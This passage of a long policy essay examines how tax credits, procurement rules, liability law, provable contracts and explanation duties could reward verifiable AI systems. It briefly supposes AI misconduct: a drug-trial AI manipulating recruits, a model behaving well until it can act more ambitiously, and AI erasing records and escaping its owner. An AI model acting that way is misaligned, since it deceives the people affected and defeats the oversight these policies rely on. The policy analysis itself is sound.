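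Haykel's version of the credit requires qualifying research to exceed the previous year's. This works well against relabelling in a stable industry, but less well in one where research budgets grow quickly every year. Haykel also requires companies to publish their findings, which would at least let outsiders see what the public had paid for. Narotzki reports a broader response to the measurement problem from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, who argue that waiting for perfect measures would itself favour capability, so governments should start with broad categories of spending and refine them later. This is a reasonable defence of the research credit, but a weaker one of the usage credit, which needs somebody to decide whether a particular system passes.

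In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether Britain or the United States would enact tax incentives by 2029 for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. A security audit is a narrower and easier test than any interpretability certificate.

### What federal agencies ask for

The US government already attaches conditions to the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, according to GovExec (2025), and OMB told them to modify existing contracts that did not meet the rules. The Department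 of Energy (2026) put the rules into effect for its own purchases in May.

GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum a vendor must supply: an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. A model card is a short account of how a developer trained and tested a model and where it performs badly. Nothing on the list requires anyone to explain the model's internal reasoning or prove anything about it. Truthfulness is a property of the output, so a vendor can meet the rule with an opaque model.

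Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that the budget office also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects vendors' secrets, but agencies cannot examine a model's internals unless the vendor volunteers access. Agencies that buy through a reseller have even less information, because they depend on the original developer's cooperation. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposed preference for interpretable models, agencies would have to ask for evidence that these rules do not require them to collect.

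### The Department of War and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows which qualities one very large buyer was willing to fight over. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received the highest cloud-security authorisation for unclassified work. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The clearance and the authorisation concern how well a company and its computers protect information, so a company can obtain both with an opaque model.

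That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

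Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company. In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed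 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

The Department wanted capability and the freedom to use the model as it chose. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, defends the demand for that freedom by arguing that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. Inspectability gave no vendor an advantage because every model on offer was opaque. Opacity still hurt Anthropic because the Department had stopped trusting the company and could not check its model. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

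Verification could have settled part of the argument. The Department's case relied on Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's weights and safeguards, and Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch. A signed record could show that the weights on a military computer are the ones the Department tested. But the appeal judges were also concerned about later versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. Nobody can yet prove or read enough about a frontier model's internals to rule out unwanted behaviour in a new version.

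Even the Department had some use for a verifiable architecture, but with a different specification from the one safety advocates have in mind. It wanted assurance that the model would carry out any lawful task. Arbel's certificate would check, among other things, that a model has safeguards against misuse, and the Department might regard some of those safeguards as defects. Anthropic's restrictions were not verifiable. They existed only in a contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used Claude. A gatekeeper could have enforced some version of them, but only if the Department had agreed to run one.

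Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. Anthropic did tell the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but much of that threat came from the ban on contractors, and a purchasing preference would not include such a ban. The dispute also makes a preference look less dependable. Anthropic had passed the Department's security checks and won a large agreement, but within eight months it was excluded over a contract term unrelated to those checks. A developer deciding whether to build a verifiable system for government buyers would have to value the preference less because of that risk.

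### Vendor factsheets in local government

City and county governments have tried asking vendors to describe their AI systems in writing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes a factsheet with 23 open questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and oversight. Completing the factsheet has become a first step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members, so it earns them a small advantage in market access. The coalition's review mainly checks that the form is complete.

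For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and collected 39 completed factsheets. Two researchers independently scored each factsheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a published scale, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, typically for phrases that would fit almost any product, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Information on testing was just as poor, and more than half of the factsheets gave no performance results. Of those, 18 named a measure but gave no number. Others claimed something like 90 per cent accuracy in internal tests, without describing the tests. No vendor reported results on a public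 dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors treated the factsheets as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. They also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to read what they told an agency, and one described its methods as "our edge". Many could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they build on models from larger developers and have no access to those models' training data or internals. Rewarding only the vendor would do little to fix this, since only the original developer can make the model verifiable.

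Some buyers wanted detailed information about training data, while one official wanted to hear only how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked. When agencies needed independent assurance, they often relied on SOC 2 or ISO certificates, which cover a company's general practices, because no comparable certificates existed for a model's behaviour or bias. A purchasing preference for interpretable systems would give these officials another claim they could not check themselves.

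The study is small, and none of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, so it shows little about how frontier developers would answer the same questions. Its evidence about the form is stronger, because the same omissions appear across 39 products. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to award a quality certificate based on factsheets alone, and recommend adding independent audits, trials and direct testing. Zero-knowledge proofs might also ease vendors' fear of disclosure. Most of the vendors interviewed said they would welcome stricter evaluation, often because it would help them stand out from competitors.

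## Strict liability with exemptions for controllable systems

Purchasing preferences and tax credits work only if somebody buys the certified system, but liability law applies to developers regardless of who their customers are, because anyone their systems injure can sue. In March 2025 Aguirre proposed raising liability for the most dangerous AI systems and exempting those that developers can show to be controllable. A month later the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed keeping liability at its present level and protecting certified developers from part of it. California debated a version of Ball's idea for a year and a half, then passed a law without the liability protection.

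### Aguirre's liability regime

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts interpret this narrowly. When the driver of a large SUV runs somebody over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual safety tests would probably win in court if a user got round the safeguards and ran an enormous online scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. Strict liability, which already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, would make the developer liable regardless of how much care it took.

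Aguirre would extend strict liability to AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Fault is hard to trace in such a system because nobody understands how it works and many companies may have helped to build it. Liability would therefore also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the whole sum from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Those who create or host a model would be liable, but its users would not. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, because Aguirre expects that ordinary fines would not deter these companies.

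Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* lists five safe harbours that would return a developer to fault-based liability:

- The system uses little computing, at least ten times less than the caps that Aguirre proposes elsewhere.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, so it can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes.
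- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

To claim the computing exemption, a developer only has to supply credible estimates. For the other exemptions, the developer writes a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and an agency or accredited auditor decides whether to approve it. A self-driving car would qualify as narrow, but existing rules for cars would still apply.

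Only the last safe harbour can reward a verifiable architecture. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability for some event and a reason to believe it, as engineers in other safety-critical fields provide when they publish expected failure rates. The best reason would be a formal proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can now prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI tools will extend such proofs to the software around a model and eventually to the model itself. But the appendix also accepts a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm. If the agency let developers base that analysis on behavioural tests, opaque models could also qualify for this safe harbour.

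Suppose, for illustration, that an opaque agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and that victims can prove fault in one case out of five. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year. If it switched to a checkable design that halved the chance of harm and qualified for the safe harbour, it would face only fault-based claims and expect to pay $10 million a year. Switching would save it an expected $90 million a year, compared with $50 million if there were no safe harbour.

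The extra $40 million comes from victims, who would go without compensation in four cases out of five. The safe harbour also weakens the incentive to keep improving. Once the developer has qualified, halving the remaining risk would save it only $5 million a year, compared with $25 million under strict liability. The developer also has a cheaper way to qualify, which is to make its opaque model passive. That would cut its expected bill to $20 million or less without any proof. It would choose the proof only if customers would pay enough extra for a system that acts by itself, which is plausible for a company whose main product is an agent.

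Aguirre treats liability as a temporary measure. A legislature can clarify who pays for harm much faster than it can set up a regulator. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to law. Once regulation is in place, complying with it would become the safe harbour. Aguirre says that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and would also let judges halt dangerous projects. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also proposes reduced liability for responsible developers, acknowledges that lawsuits come after the harm and cannot prevent all of it.

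### Ball's certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (the law of civil claims for injury or loss) when a customer misused its model, though civil rights and consumer protection claims would remain. The private body would audit each developer every year and could withdraw its certificate. A developer would also lose its protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its own model escaped its control and harmed outsiders.

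The certificate would go to the company rather than to a particular model. Developers change their models almost weekly, and models may soon learn continually, so a certificate for one version would quickly become outdated. Many legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics have also become outdated because they failed to cover reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. An auditor assessing the company can examine all its models, including those it uses internally, as well as its research practices and safety procedures.

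This sensibly addresses the slow evaluation that ruined the Orange Book, but it removes most of the reward for a verifiable architecture. The safeguards Ball wants to encourage include checking training data for security holes, monitoring for illicit use and resisting attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. A company can do all of this with an opaque model. A certifying body could also demand readable internals or proofs, but it would risk losing clients to a body that did not.

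The certificate's protection may also be worth less than it seems. If Weil is right about negligence law, a developer that follows standard practice would already win most lawsuits over misuse. The protection would be worth more if plaintiffs could win more easily, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill with that aim. Aguirre's regime does not depend on such a change, because it creates the liability that it offers an exemption from. For the same reason, developers would probably fight it much harder.

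### What California enacted

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a Californian bill, SB 813, whose original version went further than Ball's paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certifying a model or application would have protected anyone sued over injury or property damage, including companies that only used the product, unless the misconduct was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers, one of which Fathom hoped to become, would lower their standards to compete for business.

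In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but the victim could present evidence to the contrary. The amendments also made clear that certifiers would certify specific models and applications, the opposite of Ball's approach. A certificate would still mainly have described the developer's conduct, because the certifier would have judged whether the developer exercised heightened care and followed best practice. The change was therefore less of a step towards certifying architectures than it looks.

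Legislators also dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from January, lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions, and quotes the trade group TechNet complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from July, examines a version with an optional "advanced safety standard", under which verifiers would have assessed how reliable and robust a system was in operation. Legislators later removed that standard too.

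Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, as a lawyers' association had told the Senate committee, so the law gives developers almost no new advantage in court.

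A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so the audits concern procedures. OpenAI supported both laws, but the software trade group BSA objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

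Verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. Refusing their money is difficult because verification is expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The hack involved OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI paid for the tokens.

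A law that Illinois's governor signed in July requires annual outside audits of the largest frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditors report on a developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law. Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under a bipartisan draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act, licensed verifiers would check each large developer's compliance and risk policies. These measures may well make developers more careful, but none would give a developer much benefit for replacing an opaque model with a verifiable one.

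### When a claimant cannot explain the system

European law comes closer to penalising opacity itself. Since 1985 it has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which may be impossible if nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product and makes defects and causation easier to prove.

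A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is too complex for disclosure to help, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. It adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how those characteristics make the case harder to prove.

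Suppose an AI system sets insulin doses and a patient receives an overdose. If the model is opaque, the manufacturer may be unable to rebut the presumption because it does not know why the model chose that dose. With a readable model, or a reliable record of each step, the manufacturer might show that the dose followed correctly from a blood-sugar reading that a nurse had mistyped. The same evidence would expose a real defect. Readable systems therefore mainly help manufacturers that have good reason to trust their products, which creates a useful incentive without requiring a certifier.

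EU product liability law gives manufacturers only a weak incentive to make AI systems verifiable. Proof that a system met its specification would not settle a case, because the legal test is whether the product offered the safety that people are entitled to expect. One defence may even favour opaque models. Manufacturers escape liability if, while they controlled the product, nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A flaw hidden in a model's weights is more likely to qualify than a flaw in a readable program. However, manufacturers must prove the defence applies, and member states may abolish it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

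### The judgment-proof problem

A victim who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the company has. A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that being judgment-proof is one of the main reasons AI developers spend too little on safety.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a system with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the firm cannot lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A verifiable design that halves the chance of harm would save society $500 million a year but the firm only $50 million. If the design costs the firm $200 million a year in lost sales and verification, the firm will reject it, although the benefit to society is two and a half times the cost.

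The firm bears a share of the harm equal to its value divided by the damage, here 10 per cent. Larger firms have the same problem with larger disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and even a firm worth $1 trillion would bear only about 6 per cent of that. Firms have even less incentive to adopt designs that limit the damage without making an accident less likely. A gatekeeper that limited the worst case to $200 billion would save society $800 million a year but save the firm nothing, because the accident would still bankrupt it.

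Aguirre's regime would help somewhat. If victims could prove fault in one case out of five, a firm that halved the risk and entered the safe harbour would save $90 million a year. But the firm in the earlier example saved the same amount, although the expected harm is now ten times as large. Personal liability might make executives more careful, but it applies only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

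Three proposed fixes would make the industry bear more of the cost. The table shows how much each would be worth in this example if it worked perfectly.

| Rule | Yearly saving from halving the risk | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $50 million for the firm | The firm can pay out its full value |
| Damages for near misses | Up to $500 million for the firm | Near misses are much more common than catastrophes |
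| Insurance for the other $900 billion | Up to $500 million for the firm | Insurers offer it and can recognise the safer design |
| Shared residual liability | $50 million for the firm and up to $450 million for its rivals | The rivals can pay $900 billion between them |

Weil proposes damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might struggle to recruit people honestly and manipulate them into taking part. If some suffered terrible side effects and sued, ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case would also show that the company had released a system capable of deceiving people for its own ends, which might have done far worse harm elsewhere. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk, because no court could collect damages after a real catastrophe.

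If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the court could spread the uncovered $900 billion across them and charge $900 million for each, which the firm could pay. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each charge would be $90 billion, and a single case would nearly destroy the firm. Ten near misses would not be enough to cover a $16 trillion disaster. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses are rare. They may be rarest for the most dangerous systems, since a model that understands its situation could behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious.

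Courts would also have to estimate the size of a risk that never materialised. A developer that had proved a limit on what its system can do would have a strong argument for lower damages, while a developer with an opaque model would have to rely on test results. This may be the main way near-miss damages would reward verifiable architectures, but it works only if judges can tell whether a proof is sound and relevant to the risk. The rule might also tempt developers to hide near misses, so they would need to be legally required to report them.

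Compulsory insurance would make a firm pay a premium to cover harm it could not afford to compensate itself. At a fair price, $900 billion of cover against a 0.1 per cent annual risk costs $900 million a year, and a design that halves the risk cuts the premium by $450 million. The insurer would have good reason to check whether the design is safer, so it could become the demanding customer that the Orange Book lacked. But Friedman treats even ordinary insurance against AI catastrophes as a future possibility, and $900 billion is about seven times the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina. Regulators would also have to work out the greatest harm each system could do before setting the amount of cover, and Weil says that would need advances in the science of evaluation.

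Another model for dealing with uninsurable accidents is the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has helped victims of US nuclear accidents claim compensation while capping what operators owe. Weil rejects this model for AI because, although it ensures some compensation, the cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Nuclear regulators can partly make up for this with safety rules that are known to work, but AI regulators have no such rules yet.

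Friedman would instead make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible firm could not. Some US states already require insurance companies to cover a failed competitor's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, under a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The firm in the example would still save only $50 million from the safer design, but its rivals would now have $450 million a year at stake. They might pay for the design, share their safety tools or refuse to work with a firm that rejected the design.

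Firms might also take more risks if others will pay for the damage. To prevent this, Friedman suggests that rivals should normally pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own assets. The formula is a bigger problem for verifiable architectures, because computing, model size and revenue are the same whether a model is readable or opaque. A developer would therefore not lower its share by making its system checkable. The formula would need a separate discount for verification, and someone would have to decide who qualified.

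### Provable contracts

All these repairs assume that a court can find out which system caused the harm and who built it, since otherwise it can't hold anyone liable. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that very capable AI will make this impossible, because it will be able to break into computers, erase the records of what it did and disguise where it came from. Many systems will also run outside any company's control. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, more than a billion times, and can modify them on ordinary graphics cards.

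Omohundro would therefore use provable contracts to stop harmful actions before they happen. These extend "smart contracts", the programs that some cryptocurrencies use to make payments when set conditions are met. A provable contract is a gatekeeper whose rules are written in a formal language such as Lean. The AI system must supply a proof that each proposed action follows the rules, and a small program on secure hardware checks the proof.

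The AI system therefore does most of the proof writing. Omohundro expected AI to become good enough at this, and that part of the forecast has held up well. The strongest models now produce machine-checked proofs in research-level mathematics.

The rules are harder to provide. In Weil's drug trial, a provable contract could limit whom the system may contact, make it use approved wording and require a signed consent form. It could not simply forbid manipulation, because nobody has a formal definition that would cover every conversation. The trial's managers could confine the system to a fixed script, but would then lose much of the benefit of a capable AI. Omohundro hopes that AI will translate textbooks and manuals into formal rules. That should work better in engineering, where the rules already involve measurable quantities, than for harms that depend on what a person believes or wants.

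The argument also depends on secure computers, even though Omohundro says liability fails because AI will defeat today's cybersecurity. A provable contract is useless if the AI can break into the machine that checks the proofs. Omohundro answers that AI can also write software that is proved free of security holes, and that guards and fences can protect the hardware in large data centres. This is a reasonable reply, since a small checker is much easier to secure than every computer in the world, but somebody still has to build and install the secure machines before the dangerous systems arrive.

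The case against liability also does not apply equally to every developer. An AI system might erase its records, but it cannot hide the company that sells it, and if that company has no records to show, a court can presume they would have counted against it. Omohundro even describes a way to make tracing more reliable, in which cloud providers sign a record of each model's history and websites refuse models without a signed record. Liability is likely to fail mainly where someone runs a modified model anonymously or where a system has escaped its owner.

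A provable contract on the model doesn't help in those cases either, because whoever runs the model can leave the contract out. The checks would have to protect whatever the model needs in order to do harm, such as a bank's payment system or a laboratory that makes DNA to order. The owners of those systems would then pay for security that mostly benefits other people. Many would need a reason to do so, and liability for letting an unchecked AI act through their systems would give them one. Provable contracts would therefore depend on liability law more than Omohundro's argument suggests, and courts would still have to decide who pays when an action satisfies every rule but still hurts someone.

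## Explanation as a condition of sale: credit scoring and AI law

Liability law makes a company pay for an opaque system only after it has harmed someone. A law can also forbid companies to use systems whose decisions they cannot explain, and American lenders have worked under such a law for about fifty years. Their experience is the longest test so far of whether a duty to explain leads companies to choose models that people can understand.

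### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending, and two years later Congress gave rejected applicants a right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or offer to supply them on request. It cannot just say that the applicant missed the minimum score. The official commentary says the reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

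A scorecard makes this easy. It awards points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 100, and an applicant gets 40 points for payment record, 25 for card balances and 15 for length of credit history, for a total of 80. If applicants who only just pass average 45, 35 and 20, this applicant's largest shortfall is in card balances, so the lender gives high balances as the main reason. But the main reason depends on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. If the averages for all applicants are 60, 37 and 23, the largest shortfall is in payment record. The commentary allows either comparison, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

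Lenders used scorecards before the duty existed, but the law gave lenders a strong reason to keep them when more complicated methods became available. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, cited the need for explanations as an obstacle to using opaque algorithms in lending when it launched a competition to find a solution.

The usual way around this obstacle is to let an opaque model make the decision and use a separate method to produce the reasons. The best-known method adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The method starts with a typical applicant, changes one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, records how much each change moves the score, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes.

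Suppose the model deducts 10 points for a short credit history alone, 10 for high balances alone, and 100 for both together. The method attributes 10 points to whichever factor it switches first and 90 to the other, so each averages 50. The lender can then fairly report two equal reasons, but the notice would not show that the applicant could regain 90 points by paying off the balances. A simple scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so an applicant who fixes one regains exactly the points deducted for it.

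### The FICO challenge

For its competition, which ended in 2018, FICO released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Each record had 23 numerical facts, and entrants had to predict who would repay over two years and explain their predictions. FICO expected entrants to build opaque models and then explain them. A Duke University team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. It sorted the facts into ten groups, such as late payments, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the ten scores into one. The team found the model about as accurate as the neural networks they tried on the same data, and FICO gave them a special award. The IBM team that won the main prize also built a readable model, using short rules.

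Rudin made the general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell which. Rudin also disputed the belief that accurate models must be opaque. In data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use for this purpose and that can take more than 100 pieces of information.

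Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same table about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The argument suits tables because each column already means something to a person, unlike the pixels of a photograph or the numbers inside a language model. The performance gap for language models is a separate question.

Some evidence from credit data is less favourable to readable models. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 prediction methods on eight sets of credit records and found that several complex ones beat logistic regression, the standard method behind scorecards. They did not test the best readable models of the kind Rudin builds, which might still match the complex ones. Even a small gap in accuracy can matter to a lender. On $10 billion of loans, cutting the default rate from 3 per cent to 2.9 per cent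 avoids $10 million of defaults. A lender may reasonably pay for that improvement if it can still give lawful reasons for its decisions.

### What the regulator accepts

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation B, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for denying credit, even if they don't understand their own model, according to Visbanking's *CFPB: Borrowers Entitled to Explanation for Credit Denial*. In a footnote, the CFPB said lenders could use after-the-fact explanations only if they could validate their accuracy, and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

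Further guidance in 2023 covered models that use data not normally found in a credit file, such as records of consumers' behaviour. The lender must name the factor that affected its decision, even if it would surprise the applicant, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). This gives lenders a modest incentive to use sensible factors, since few would want to tell a customer that their choice of shop counted against them.

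Lenders are also responsible for the notices when another company supplies the model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. This rule is well designed, because a lender that cannot get reasons from its supplier cannot lawfully use the product to refuse anyone, so it has to demand them before it buys. Vendors in the GovAI Coalition's scheme, by contrast, often could not describe the models they had built on and lost little by leaving answers blank.

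The duty to give reasons is part of the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the CFPB's guidance. The Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the rules on indirect discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but none to the rules on reasons for refusal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Bureau removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking rule that fell more heavily on a protected group. Removing it may affect which models lenders choose, because readable models make such rules easier to find and lenders now have one less reason to want them.

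An opaque model can therefore qualify if the lender has a method for extracting reasons and some evidence that the method works. The applicant sees only a few lines of text, which look the same whether they come from a scorecard or an approximation of a neural network. In the earlier notation, *q* is close to *p* unless an examiner checks the approximation. The duty probably kept lending models simple for decades, but mostly because nobody yet had a convenient way to explain complex ones.

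### The EU AI Act and SB 53

The EU's AI Act applies a similar condition to many more uses. It classes credit scoring as "high-risk", along with systems for hiring, education, policing and other sensitive uses. A company that sells such a system must keep technical documents, build in automatic logging, and make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. People affected by certain decisions can also ask whoever used the system to clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. But sellers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, so no outside certifier has to confirm before the sale that the interpretation is faithful.

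A ruling under the EU's data protection law shows that an explanation may need to reveal little of the model. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn how the company had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The court was right that most people cannot use a formula, and the second kind of explanation helps a customer most. But a company can produce that explanation for any model, including an opaque one, by changing the inputs and running the model again.

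The Act originally applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. With that delay, a developer that had prepared a readable system for the original date would have paid for it well before its rivals had to.

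Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They must document their models and summarise the training data. The Act classes the most powerful models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Developers of these models must also test them, including with hostile inputs, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. None of these duties requires a developer to explain why its model produces a particular output.

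California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises those assessments and describes any involvement of outside evaluators. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These rules cover what companies disclose, so a developer can comply fully with a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

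Other American rules have followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires published safety frameworks and accounts of each model's capabilities and risks, and proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. By August 2026, three states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), the advocacy group behind one of the tax-credit proposals. ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Under that practice, developers need permission to sell but have no published test to design for.

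### The audit gap

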